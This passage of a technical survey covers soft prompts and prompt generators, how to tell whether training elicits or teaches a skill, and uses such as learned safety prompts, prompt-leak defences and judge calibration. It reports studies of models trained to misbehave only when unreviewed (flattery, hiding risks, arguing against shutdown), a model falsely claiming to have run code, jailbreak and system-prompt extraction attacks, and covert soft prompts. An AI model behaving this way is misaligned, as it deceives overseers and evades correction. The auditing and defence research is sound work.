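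Both teams must work on the same changed model. If LoRA produced a behaviour that soft prompts could not elicit from the original model, LoRA might have added it. Password-locked and circuit-broken models already meet this requirement, and each has a known input that elicits the behaviour. A harder version would also let the first team train against the soft prompts. An open question in the post is whether any fine-tuning could completely block the soft prompts' unwanted effects while preserving the model's useful capabilities.

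## Telling whether training revealed a skill or supplied it

Suppose a frozen model answers 40% of a set of chemistry questions correctly, and 70% with a trained prompt generator attached. The chemistry behind the improvement could be in the frozen model or in the generator. The frozen model's weights have not changed, so any chemistry it contributes was there before training. But training did change the generator, which processes every question before the frozen model answers. The generator could have learned some chemistry, worked out the answer and encoded it in the soft prompt, leaving the frozen model only to put it into words.

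The skill could also lie in a pretrained part of the generator. Levine and colleagues' generator starts from T5-Base, and SoftCoT's starts from a complete language model, Llama-3.2-1B. Both had already learned a great deal from text. INTACT rules out this possibility because its generator has no pretrained encoder and works only from the frozen model's hidden states.

A constant soft prompt is easier to judge because it is the same for every question, so it cannot contain the result of a calculation about any particular one. It can supply fixed information, such as a formula or a habit of checking, but the frozen model has to do the calculation for each question. Zhang and colleagues found that their 256-vector mathematics prompt acted mainly through the answer tokens attending to it directly, and much less by changing how the model processed the question. A generator can supply computation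 as well as fixed information, but most attempts to separate elicitation from teaching measure only the information.

### Leaving training almost no room

One approach is to train so few numbers that they could not hold the skill. Thirteen numbers of 16 bits each take up 26 bytes, the same as the text "check every step carefully". That is enough for a hint, a short rule, or the three-digit answers to about twenty questions. If a model becomes much better at a broad task after such a small change, nearly all the skill must have been in the original weights.

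*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measures how many weights must be trained to close the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. If the two score 40 and 80, a version with a few trained weights that scores 60 has closed half the gap. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to 50% of the gap, and closing 95% took thousands to tens of thousands.

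An S-shaped logistic curve fits the relationship. For example, a hypothetical curve that is logistic in the logarithm of the number of weights and passes through 50% at 100 weights and 95% at 10,000 would give 19% at 10 weights and 81% at 1,000. Once half the gap is closed, each further tenfold increase closes less of it. The pattern held across tasks, model families and sizes, including reasoning models. The counts are upper bounds because the weights were chosen at random, and a better choice might need fewer.

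Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went lower still. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes a weight matrix W to

W + UΣ(Σᵢ vᵢPᵢ)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V come from W itself and describe the two directions in which it acts most strongly. Each Pᵢ is a fixed random 2 × 2 matrix. Training sets only the numbers vᵢ, which many matrices in the model can share. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

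| Trained numbers | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Average of six maths benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2 | 64.6 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 53.2 |
| 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 55.2 |

On average, 13 numbers closed two-thirds of the gap and 196 closed 87%. The first and last rows come from another group's tests, so the comparison is not exact.

The paper's best-known result is a larger gain, from 76 to 91, achieved by training 13 numbers in separate runs that used only GSM8K. But the same untrained model also scored 88.2 on this benchmark, so a different test format could probably have produced much of the 15-point gain without training. Morris and colleagues suspect that the knowledge was already in the weights and that training changed only the style, for instance by making the model write longer solutions.

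A model may have a skill that training only a few numbers fails to reveal. When Morris and colleagues trained 13 numbers on worked solutions instead of rewards, the model scored only 83. They suggest that worked solutions contain many details irrelevant to getting the answer right, and that such a small update cannot separate these from the details that matter. A reward depends only on whether the answer was correct. Llama-3 models also needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen was pretrained on similar problems.

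Training so few numbers doesn't require gradients. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, proposed values for the TinyLoRA numbers, counted how many problems the model solved with them, and used the counts to choose the next values. Across ten models, this search matched or beat reinforcement learning when training at most four numbers. On models with 7 to 8 billion weights, it needed about 2,000 attempted solutions on average to pass the final accuracy that reinforcement learning reached after 101,000.

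That comparison favours the search because it optimised the same measure of accuracy that the test used, while reinforcement learning optimised a slightly different one. The comparison still limits how much the training could have taught, because 2,000 right-or-wrong results carry at most 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes.

### Excess description length

Counting the trained parameters gives only an upper limit on what training could have stored. Donoway and colleagues instead estimate how much useful information a model took from its training data. They measure loss in bits (base-2 logarithms), so an answer with a probability of 25% has a loss of 2 bits, and one with a probability of 87% has a loss of 0.2 bits.

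Imagine that Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model. Alice has a list of questions with answers, and Bob has only the questions. Alice sends the first answer in a code based on the model's predictions, which gives likely answers short messages. Both then train their copies on that answer and move on to the next. The total length of the messages is

MDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ), for i from 1 to n,

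where θᵢ₋₁ stands for the trained weights after i − 1 answers and ℓ is the loss. MDL is short for minimum description length.

If the final weights θ\* have an average loss of L_test on new questions, Alice would need n × L_test bits to send n new answers. The excess description length is the difference:

EDL = MDL − n × L_test(θ\*).

EDL measures what the model absorbed in training that helps it with new questions. Training on random labels shows why EDL subtracts n × L_test from MDL. A model can memorise such labels, but they don't help it predict new ones, so MDL and n × L_test grow together and EDL stays near zero.

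Suppose two models start by guessing at random on questions with four options, so each has an initial loss of 2 bits. One already has the skill in latent form, and its losses on successive answers are 2.0, 0.6 and then 0.2 for the rest. The other has to learn the skill, and its losses are 2.0, 2.0, 1.9, 1.7, 1.3, 0.8, 0.4 and then 0.2 for the rest. Suppose also that each model trains once on each answer and that its test loss equals its loss on the next answer.

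| Training answers | Latent skill: MDL | Latent skill: EDL | EDL per answer | Absent skill: MDL | Absent skill: EDL | EDL per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.40 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.10 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 0.55 | 7.6 | 2.4 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 0.28 | 10.3 | 8.7 | 1.09 |
| 16 | 5.4 | 2.2 | 0.14 | 11.9 | 8.7 | 0.54 |

The two models are indistinguishable before training and equally good after eight answers, but the model with the latent skill absorbed 2.2 bits and the other absorbed 8.7. The EDL per answer falls from the start in one model and rises before falling in the other.

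Donoway and colleagues expect the same two patterns in real models. In elicitation, the first few examples show the model which of its skills to use, and later ones add little. In teaching, early examples may help little until the model has seen enough parts of the skill to generalise. If a task requires ten separate facts and each example shows one at random, the model needs about 29 examples on average to see them all.

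The researchers report both patterns in companion experiments on Llama, Qwen and TinyStories models. The most convincing test changed what a model knew beforehand. When they first taught it a skill such as multiplication in one notation, training on a related task looked like elicitation rather than teaching, and the information required fell by a factor of 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* also reports controlled experiments that link the patterns to prior knowledge, on tasks from arithmetic to instruction following.

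In the experiments, LoRA and similar methods begin to fall behind full fine-tuning when each trained parameter has to absorb too much information. This happens at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter in elicitation and at 1 bit or more in teaching. Eliciting a skill with an EDL of 100 bits would therefore take roughly 1,000 to 10,000 parameters, similar to the parameter counts that closed 95% of the gap in the parameter study. Donoway and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for these thresholds.

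EDL depends on the training method, so a badly chosen learning rate can make a latent skill look like one the model learned slowly. A change of answer format can also distort the early part of the curve, because a model learns a phrase like "The answer is" before it improves at the task. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the loss on the answer itself. Their analysis covers training on example answers but not yet reinforcement learning, where the smallest updates have worked best.

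### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to tendencies. Almost any language model can write an angry reply, but an auditor wants to know whether a particular model tends to do so in some situation the auditor has not thought of. The researchers expected that a model with a hidden tendency would pick up the behaviour more easily when training can change only some of its weights.

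They collect blatant examples of the suspected behaviour and train a random fraction p of the weights (or of a LoRA's weights, in larger models), usually for 100 steps. Another language model then scores how strongly the behaviour appears in answers to new prompts. They divide this by the score after training all the weights:

R = score with fraction p / score with all weights.

An R of 0.64 means the limited training produced 64% of the effect of unrestricted training. The number means little by itself, so they repeat the procedure on a control, which is either a model believed to lack the behaviour or a different behaviour in the same model.

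The most controlled experiment used five versions of Qwen3-8B trained to misbehave only when told that nobody reviews their responses. The five faults were flattering bad reasoning, leaving out risks, leaving tasks unfinished, arguing against being shut down and recommending harmful quick fixes. Each model had a twin trained to behave well in every case. Ten standard methods of eliciting the hidden behaviour, with 100 responses each, did not distinguish the models from their twins. Training 5% of the weights distinguished all five pairs, although the examples did not mention the absence of review.

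| Model tested | Hidden behaviour | Control | Fraction that showed a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five versions of Qwen3-8B | Misbehaving when nobody reviews responses | Well-behaved twins | 3–10% for most, 10–50% for unfinished tasks |
| Seven models from AuditBench, a public test suite | Various, such as opposing AI regulation | Qwen3-14B | Clearest at 10–20% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Apparent distress in long conversations | Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B | 15–25% |
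| Gemma-3-27B | The same | Answering in Greek, mentioning birds | 5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Claiming to have run code it did not run | Angry outbursts, recommending hard drugs | 5% |

The training examples for the AuditBench models were related to the hidden behaviour but did not match it. For example, the model that opposed AI regulation trained on answers that dismissed safety checks and urged rapid deployment. But Kane and colleagues chose models that showed their behaviour clearly compared with Qwen3-14B, so these were probably easier cases.

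The last two models are better evidence for real audits, since nobody planted their behaviours. With 5% of the LoRA weights, Qwen3.6 scored an R of 0.64 for falsely claiming to have run code and 0.00 for both controls. Another group's large search over prompts had found these false claims but neither of the other behaviours.

This agreement could have another cause. Developers train models hard against angry outbursts and drug recommendations, and that training might slow the learning of both behaviours whether or not a rare prompt can trigger them. The controls, answering in Greek and mentioning birds, avoid this problem, though some styles may be harder to learn than others.

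The method also failed in one comparison. When Kane and colleagues dropped the twins and trained each of the five Qwen3-8B models on all five behaviours, four of the models learned their own behaviour far more readily than the other four behaviours. The model that left tasks unfinished did not, and none of the other models learned that behaviour well either. The researchers suspect its format is the cause, since it involves stopping partway through a list while the other behaviours involve ordinary prose.

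The fraction is also hard to choose, because no model learns anything if it is too small and every model learns the behaviour if it is too large. The useful range ran from 3% to 50% in these experiments, which an auditor would not know in advance. Even for Gemma's distress, matching unrestricted training took 15 to 25% of the weights in one experiment, while 5% came close in another. Kane and colleagues have not measured how often the method raises a false alarm or misses a behaviour. The method also requires examples of the behaviour and does not reveal what triggers it.

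### Why these budgets do not fit prompt generators

Prompt generators have far more trained numbers than the studies of elicitation allow, and several also contain a pretrained network.

| What training sets | Trained numbers | Pretrained network in the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights that close up to half the gap | 10–100 | – |
| Random weights that close 95% of it | Thousands to tens of thousands | – |
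| One constant soft vector of width 4,096 | 4,096 | – |
| IDPG, the part that depends on the input | 14,352 | The frozen model itself |
| LoPA, on RoBERTa-Large | 1.6 million | A small encoder |
| SoftCoT, on Llama-3.1-8B | About 8 million | Llama-3.2-1B |
| Levine and colleagues' generator | 25 million | T5-Base |
| INTACT | 107 million | None |

Only IDPG's small input-dependent part falls within the range that closed 95% of the gap. INTACT's generator is nearly as large as the smallest GPT-2, a complete language model from 2019. Nordby's conditional distance counts the vectors in the shortest prompt that works, but it would not count the network that produces them.

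The amount of training data sometimes gives a tighter limit. In INTACT's mathematics experiments, the reinforcement stage ran for 800 steps with 96 solutions in each, so the rewards carried at most 76,800 bits, or less than 10 kilobytes. On Llama-3.2-1B, this stage raised the GSM8K score from 44.2 to 48.7, almost all of INTACT's gain on that model. The stage could hardly have taught much new arithmetic with so little information, so it probably drew out skills that were already there. But by then the generator had trained on hundreds of thousands of written calculations, so the skills could have been in the generator as well as the frozen model.

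The same ambiguity affects excess description length (EDL). A low EDL would suggest that the combined system already had the skill, without showing which part had it. If the generator's pretrained encoder could do the task, the system would learn quickly even if the frozen model could not do it. A high EDL would also be ambiguous, because a new generator has to learn to produce prompts that the frozen model can use, even when the frozen model already has the skill.

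### Tests that would locate the skill

The most direct test is to remove the frozen model and train a very simple classifier to predict the answer from the soft prompt alone. If the classifier succeeds on new questions, the answer is already in the prompt before the frozen model writes anything. The classifier has to be simple, or it might learn the task itself.

For INTACT, a second classifier would need to use the hidden states that the generator receives, because the frozen model might have computed the answer before the generator ran. If only the classifier on the prompt succeeds, the generator probably did the calculation. Tire and colleagues do not include this test in their main experiments. Their experiment with prompts made for other questions does not show which network computed the information in a prompt.

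SoftCoT allows a rough version of the same test, because its assistant can answer questions by itself. Llama-3.2-1B alone scored 44.0 on GSM8K in Tire and colleagues' tests, far below the 81.0 that SoftCoT reached with Llama-3.1-8B, so the assistant cannot account for most of the combined system's skill. It could still account for the small gain over the frozen model's 79.6, if it helped on questions that the frozen model gets wrong. The results with Qwen make this less likely, since a larger assistant hardly helped.

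Another test keeps the generator and replaces the frozen model with an untrained one. If the system still learns the task, the skill cannot have come from pretraining. Genewein and colleagues did this with constant prompts, and their untrained transformer learned to predict coin flips almost optimally. For a task with written answers, failure would prove less, because an untrained model might be unable to write out an answer the generator gave it. A fairer control would be a model that writes fluently but was never trained on the subject.

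INTACT's results on models of different sizes come close to such a control. With generators of the same design, Llama-3.2-3B reached 79.3 but Llama-3.2-1B reached only 48.7. This suggests that the result depends heavily on the frozen model, because a generator that did most of the arithmetic should have helped the weakest model most, as that model makes the most mistakes. However, a weaker model also gives the generator poorer hidden states, which may be why the generator failed.

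One could apply the parameter-budget approach here by shrinking the generator. If the gain survives after most of the generator's trained parameters are removed, the generator is unlikely to be doing the task itself. Narrowing IDPG's bottleneck barely reduced accuracy, which is consistent with elicitation, although IDPG's tasks did not require written answers. Tire and colleagues varied how many vectors the generator produced, but kept its size at about 107 million weights in their main experiments. A TinyLoRA-style update inside an already trained generator would not help, because the rest of the generator could already contain the skill.

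The best evidence so far comes from testing the generator on a kind of task that was absent from its training. INTACT's multi-subject generator trained on no commonsense questions, yet it raised commonsense scores far more than a constant prefix did. It also had no pretrained encoder, so it had little opportunity to learn everyday facts, and those facts almost certainly came from the frozen model. The generator may have learned something more general, such as how to weigh the options in a question. Some of the gain on ECQA, one of the three commonsense benchmarks, could also come from better formatting, because the scoring program found no answer in about 11% of the frozen model's responses. Levine and colleagues' main comparison doesn't provide this kind of evidence, because it tested the generator on new examples from datasets it had trained on.

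All of these tests would be easier to trust if researchers first tried them on models whose skills they knew. Greenblatt et al. and Hofstätter et al. have already built models with deliberately hidden skills. A researcher could pair one of these with a similar model that never had the skill and train the same generator on both. The generator would be supplying the skill if it worked equally well on both models, and eliciting it if it worked only on the model with the hidden skill. The researcher could then check whether the other tests led to the same conclusion.

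## Controlling behaviour with input-dependent prompts

A prompt generator can control a frozen model's behaviour when its input includes a description, c, of the behaviour someone wants. The generator then computes P(x, c) instead of P(x), where c can be a number, a label or a sentence. Training pairs each value of c with examples that have the property it describes, and afterwards a user can change the model's behaviour by changing c. Some generators take only c as input, so only the frozen model processes the text.

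### Settings for chess and mazes

Nordby, who proposed conditional distance as a measure of how accessible a behaviour is, also built generators that take only settings. Each prompt vector has its own two-layer network, similar to IDPG's, with 128 numbers in the middle and a smooth relative of ReLU called Mish between the layers. For two settings and the 160-million-parameter Pythia, whose embeddings are 768 numbers wide, each network has

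(2 × 128 + 128) + (128 × 768 + 768) = 99,456

trained numbers. The longest chess prompts had 1,024 vectors, so the generator had about 102 million trained numbers, nearly two-thirds as many as the frozen model.

For chess, the settings are the two players' ratings. The generator trained on games from the website Lichess, together with the players' real ratings. In principle, a user could ask for moves typical of a beginner or a master. The approach resembles that of decision transformers, which learn from examples labelled with how well they turned out and are later given the label of a good outcome.

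In the pathfinding task, the frozen model receives an 8 × 8 board as text and has to write the moves from A to B. The settings are the numbers of wasted and invalid moves. Suppose A is in the top-left corner of a 3 × 3 board and B is in the middle. Two moves, east and south, are enough. The sequence east, west, north, east, south takes five moves, so it wastes three. One of those three, north, is invalid because it would leave the board. The generator would train on this sequence with the settings 3 and 1. After training, settings of 0 and 0 should produce a shortest path.

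The table shows the losses for the smallest and largest models on each task.

| Prompt vectors | Mazes, 70 million | Mazes, 410 million | Chess, 70 million | Chess, 160 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 3.69 | 2.99 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 1.15 | 1.08 | 1.95 | 1.66 |
| 16 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 1.31 | 1.20 |
| 64 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| 1,024 | – | – | 1.00 | 0.91 |

These falls in loss do not show that the settings worked, because a model can greatly lower its loss just by learning the answer format. Nordby did not count how often the output had the requested number of wasted or invalid moves, and did not train constant prompts for comparison.

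The published samples are mixed. When asked for two extra and two invalid moves, the largest model with 64 vectors gave an answer that was perfect apart from a stray line break. When asked for one of each, the same model described another board as both unsolvable and finished, though it was neither. The smallest model with one vector wrote properly formatted moves that were mostly unrelated to the board. In chess, even the best model struggled to produce legal moves, so nobody could compare its playing strength with the requested rating.

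A better test would run the same boards with settings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 wasted moves and count the results. It should also include the obvious alternative, a constant soft prompt followed by the settings written as text. Nordby expects this alternative could often do the same job, and used generators mainly to avoid writing the settings into a text prompt.

### Learned safety prompts

Companies commonly put a safety prompt, a written instruction to refuse harmful requests, before a conversation. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) examined how such prompts affect the hidden states of eight chat models with about 7 billion weights each. They compared 100 harmful questions with 100 harmless ones built around the same verbs, such as how to dispose of evidence and how to dispose of recyclable materials. The two groups were already separated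 in the models' hidden states without a safety prompt, and adding one hardly increased the separation. The prompt mainly moved both groups in a direction associated with refusal, which would explain why safety prompts also make models refuse harmless questions.

Their method, DRO, starts from the embeddings of a written safety prompt and trains them as a fixed soft prompt. It takes the hidden state at the last position of the top layer and computes a refusal score f from it. Let h₀ be this state with the original prompt and h_P the state with the trained one. For a harmful question, the main loss is

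−log σ(f(h_P) − f(h₀)),

where σ is the sigmoid function, so training raises the refusal score. For a harmless question, the loss is −log(1 − σ(f(h_P) − f(h₀))), and training lowers the score. The score depends on only four directions in the hidden state. Another term penalises movement in all the other directions, to protect the model's general abilities.

The table gives averages over the eight models. AdvBench is a set of harmful requests, and the attack adds a string of characters designed to make a model comply. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to an older OpenAI model's.

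| Safety prompt | Complied, AdvBench (%) | Complied, AdvBench under attack (%) | Harmless questions refused (%) | AlpacaEval wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4 | 54.1 | – | – |
| Written | 10.3 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 62.5 |
| Ordinary prompt tuning | 6.8 | 9.4 | – | 56.3 |
| DRO | 1.4 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 63.5 |

Ordinary prompt tuning, trained on example replies to the same 200 questions, had worse side effects than DRO. It lowered the quality of general answers by six points, and on Llama-2-chat it also weakened the defence, raising compliance under attack from 0% with the written prompt to 27%. DRO without its penalty term scored only 52.6 on AlpacaEval, so the penalty seems to preserve general ability.

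DRO did not always restore a model's original quality. Llama-2-chat, which already had extensive safety training, won 66% of its AlpacaEval comparisons with no safety prompt, 47% with the written one and 54% with DRO. Without a safety prompt, it complied with none of the AdvBench requests, and with only 2% under attack, so leaving the prompt out may have been the better choice for this model. The attack strings came from an attack on Llama-2-chat that did not take DRO into account, and an attacker who could try strings against the model with DRO might do better.

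A successor, *Sysformer* (Sharma, Jin and colleagues, 2025), makes the safety prompt depend on the user's message. It starts from the embeddings of the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a model. Two rounds of self-attention and cross-attention, each with its own layers, then add information from the user's message. The resulting vectors replace the original embeddings one for one, so the frozen model's input stays the same length. If each attention layer has the usual four square matrices, the generator for a model of width 4,096 has about 270 million trained parameters.

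The generator is trained on several losses at once. For harmful requests, it learns to make the model give a stock refusal. For harmless ones, it learns to make the model start with a stock phrase of agreement or, in another version, give the reply it would have given under the original system prompt. The latter is similar in aim to INTACT's preservation loss. A further loss penalises the squared distance between the new and original prompts, to preserve the developer's other instructions.

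Sharma and colleagues tested five models of up to 8 billion weights. They report raising refusals of harmful requests by up to 80% and compliance with harmless ones by up to 90%. Adding a few jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying) to the training examples made the models up to 100% more robust to them. These are best cases, and the test sets are small, since both benchmarks use the same 100 harmless prompts and leave only 30 of them for testing.

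It is also unclear how much a safety prompt gains from depending on the input. Zheng and colleagues found that frozen models already distinguish harmful from harmless questions, and that DRO's fixed prompt was enough to make them act on it. An input-dependent prompt should help most with requests that the frozen model misjudges, such as disguised harmful ones. The generator would then have to recognise the harm itself, with little more than token embeddings as input and a few hundred examples to learn from.

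### Protecting instructions and calibrating judges

A system prompt often contains a company's own work, and users can get models to reveal it. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) sent publicly available attack prompts to 1,200 applications on six commercial platforms. On every platform, more than 80% of the applications leaked their instructions. About half of those that leaked had told the model to keep the instructions secret. A few of the leaked prompts contained passwords or keys for other services.

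The researchers traced successful attacks to "attention drift", in which the model's attention moves from the instruction about secrecy to the attacker's request as it begins its reply. Their defence, AREA, puts a fixed soft prompt directly after that instruction and trains it to draw attention back. Soft prompts can shift relative attention only from the second layer up, but AREA's vectors can also attend to the instruction, because they come after it, and pass on its content.

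AREA prevented leaks about as well as the best earlier defences, while the applications were on average over 33% more usable. The earlier soft-prompt defences replace the whole system prompt with learned vectors, which can damage the instructions an application needs to work, whereas AREA keeps the text and only adds to it. The platform has to provide the defence because training the vectors requires access to the model's weights.

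Soft prompts can also make automated judges more reliable. Companies use language models to rate chatbot replies, but these ratings often disagree with people's. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) trained fixed soft prompts of 32 vectors on 9,615 replies from shopping chatbots. Three people had rated each reply from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. Each of four frozen models got a separate prompt for each type of rating.

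They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for chance and negative for systematic disagreement. The soft prompts improved agreement in all 12 cases. Alpha for the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, rose from −0.76 to 0.75 on bias. On all three ratings, Qwen3.5-9B with soft prompts agreed with people more than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra did.

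Such large gains partly reflect how badly the untuned judges used the scale. With a short written rubric, Llama-3.1-8B's agreement score on toxicity was −0.54, but it rose to 0.39 when the researchers reversed the model's ratings. Giving the model the longer guideline written for the human raters raised agreement to 0.64 without training. The soft prompts also beat this guideline, but by a smaller margin. The OpenAI models had only the short rubric, so the longer guideline might have helped them too. For each soft prompt, Janusko and colleagues chose whichever of two starting points had the better test score, which slightly inflates the results.

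As a control, 32 untrained random vectors sometimes improved a judge that performed very poorly, but the trained prompts did better in nearly every case. The trained prompts also worked on ToxiGen, a different collection of toxic and harmless statements, though less well. Qwen3.5-9B reached 0.62 on ToxiGen and Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.41, while three of the four untuned models had negative scores. The study has no comparison with LoRA. A judge trained this way copies its human raters, including any mistakes they share.

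### Steering vectors made for each request

A steering vector Δ shifts every hidden state at a chosen layer by the same amount. In the one-layer formula, a soft prompt instead moves the output at position i by αᵢ(vₛ − tᵢ), which depends on how much attention that position gives to the prompt. A steering vector also takes up no room in the input, and a user can strengthen or weaken its effect by multiplying Δ by a number.

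Most steering vectors are constant, with one for each behaviour. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to produce a new vector from a written request, such as "output using C/C++ programming syntax", and the frozen model's hidden states for the user's question. The network is large, since it is a copy of the frozen model with its later layers removed and cross-attention added, and training updates all of it. Starting from random weights instead of the pretrained ones lowered the score on familiar requests from 0.73 to 0.60.

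Another model gives each reply three grades from 0 to 2, for answering the question, following the request and reading fluently. The score is their harmonic mean, so grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any zero makes the score zero. The table shows scores for two Gemma-2 models, on requests that appeared in training and on new ones.

| Method | 2 billion, familiar | 2 billion, new | 9 billion, familiar | 9 billion, new |
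|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.73 | 0.76 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | – | 0.60 | – |
| Best constant steering vector | 0.51 | – | 0.63 | – |
| HyperSteer, from the request only | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| HyperSteer, from the request and the question's text | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| HyperSteer, from the request and hidden states | 0.74 | 0.61 | 1.09 | 0.93 |

Comparing these versions tests input dependence fairly directly. On new requests to the smaller model, adding the question's text raised the score from 0.37 to 0.48, and using the frozen model's hidden states raised it to 0.61. Some of the second gain could come from the extra cross-attention layers. The full version also scored higher on new requests than constant vectors did on requests they were trained on. But it tied with a written prompt on training requests and scored lower than the written prompt on new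 ones.

A broader comparison, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable to steering. It tested 23 methods on the same two models and also measured side effects on knowledge, mathematics, bias, refusals and other abilities. Any steering method that expressed the requested concept more strongly than written prompts also caused more damage overall. Increasing the steering strength usually increased both the concept's expression and the damage.

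After training the controls in English, they tested the 2-billion-weight model on questions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Each change in the table is relative to the uncontrolled model, on a scale from 0 to 2. The last column shows how much of the gain in overall score remained in the new languages.

| Method | Gain in concept, English | Gain in concept, other languages | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages | Overall gain kept |
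|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 92% |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 57% |

HyperSteer expressed the concept as strongly as before, but its replies strayed further from the question and their fluency fell by 0.45, compared with 0.16 in English. Checking only whether the concept appeared would have missed these declines.

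HyperSteer may have been at a disadvantage in these tests because they used only 500 training concepts. Sun and colleagues had trained it on up to about 16,000 requests and found that training on more requests improved results on new ones. Neither comparison includes soft prompts, so we don't know whether a generated prompt would degrade in the same way.

### Advice written in words

Soft prompts and steering vectors both require access to a model's internals, which the strongest commercial models don't offer. *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains a small open model, such as Qwen2.5-7B, to write advice for each input, which a larger model receives as ordinary text. The advisor in effect generates input-dependent hard prompts.

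Gradients cannot pass through the commercial model, so the advisor is trained by the same kind of reinforcement learning as INTACT's generator, with each piece of advice scored by the answer it leads to. Training on 200 tasks, with 20 passes through them and eight attempts at each task per pass, requires 32,000 answers from the commercial model. Asawa and colleagues therefore trained their advisors with cheap models and then used the same advisors with stronger ones.

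| Task and measure | Cheap model alone | With untrained advisor | With trained advisor | Stronger model alone | With the same trained advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax returns, accuracy (%) | 64.8 | 52.0 | 76.8 | 67.2 | 85.6 |
| Translation from Kalamang, score | 33.1 | 33.2 | 45.8 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| Fixing software, average steps | 19.1 | 13.7 | 14.4 | 31.7 | 26.3 |

On tax returns, the cheap model was GPT-4.1 mini and the stronger one was GPT-5.2. The model answered, received advice and revised its answer. An untrained advisor lowered accuracy by almost 13 points, so the gain did not come simply from a second attempt. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because the test had only 25 tax returns.

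On software tasks, the untrained advisor saved slightly more steps than the trained one, but the share of problems solved fell from 61.2% to 52.6%. Training the advisor brought that share back to 61.2% and kept most of the saving. For Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, the advice probably supplied knowledge that the cheap model lacked. It gave GPT-5 less new information, and GPT-5's score rose by only 1.6 points.

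Asawa and colleagues also gave the advisor hidden goals, such as particular users' writing preferences, which it could discover only through rewards. GPT-5 satisfied these preferences 85 to 100% of the time with a trained advisor, compared with 40 to 60% with fixed prompts optimised by other methods. An input-dependent prompt should have a clear advantage in such cases, because the task did not state the preference but the user's name identified it.

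Written advice works across models, including models from different companies, whereas soft prompts usually work only with the model they were trained with. People can also read written advice, unlike soft prompts. However, it needs a much larger generator, which learns from a less informative training signal and takes time to write the advice.

### Can people check a soft prompt?

Looking up the word nearest to each vector, as Lester and colleagues did, can be very misleading. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) reports soft prompts that performed a task well even though their nearest words formed an arbitrary sentence, such as instructions for a different task. For example, a prompt that makes a model classify the sentiment of a text might read as an instruction to reverse it.

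In *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023) found that soft prompts lie away from natural language in the embedding space, so comparing them with words can be misleading. They warn that someone could use unreadable prompts to manipulate a deployed model unnoticed.

DRO's prompts seem to be an exception, because they stayed very close to the text they started from. For 18 of the 24 prompts that Zheng and colleagues trained, the nearest words were exactly those of the original safety prompt, and the other six differed slightly. Yet compliance with harmful requests fell from 10.3% to 1.4% after training. A reviewer who looked only at the words would have missed this change, and a prompt trained to weaken safety might be just as hard to spot.

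In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained soft prompts of 20 vectors for 635 varied language tasks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then used LoRA to train a copy of the same model to translate a soft prompt into a written description of its task. They trained this copy on 539 of the tasks and tested it on the other 96 by using its descriptions as written prompts.

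The descriptions scored 0.22 on a measure of overlap with the correct answers, compared with about 0.7 for the soft prompts, so they kept 32% of the original performance. An earlier method, which asks the frozen model to describe the prompt, kept 13%.

The 32% figure understates how well the translator identified the tasks. On the training tasks, the official instructions scored only about 0.2 as prompts, so even a perfect description would lose most of the soft prompt's performance. About a quarter of the translations did at least as well as the official instructions. The soft prompt must contain much that such a description leaves out, perhaps the exact format of the answers or rules for difficult cases.

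Kongsomjit and colleagues point out that their translator learned to describe what a task is, but not how the prompt makes the model solve it. That missing part could matter most in a safety check. Suppose a soft prompt sorts job applications by skill but also marks down applicants from one town. "Sort applications by skill" would describe the task reasonably well but leave out the bias, which a reviewer needs to know about.

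The translator's mistakes can also be hard to notice because it writes fluently. For a prompt used to rate film reviews from terrible to great, the translator described a task of sorting sentences into invitations, retweets and other information. For another prompt, it correctly named the labels "subjective" and "objective" but wrongly described the texts as reviews of food products.

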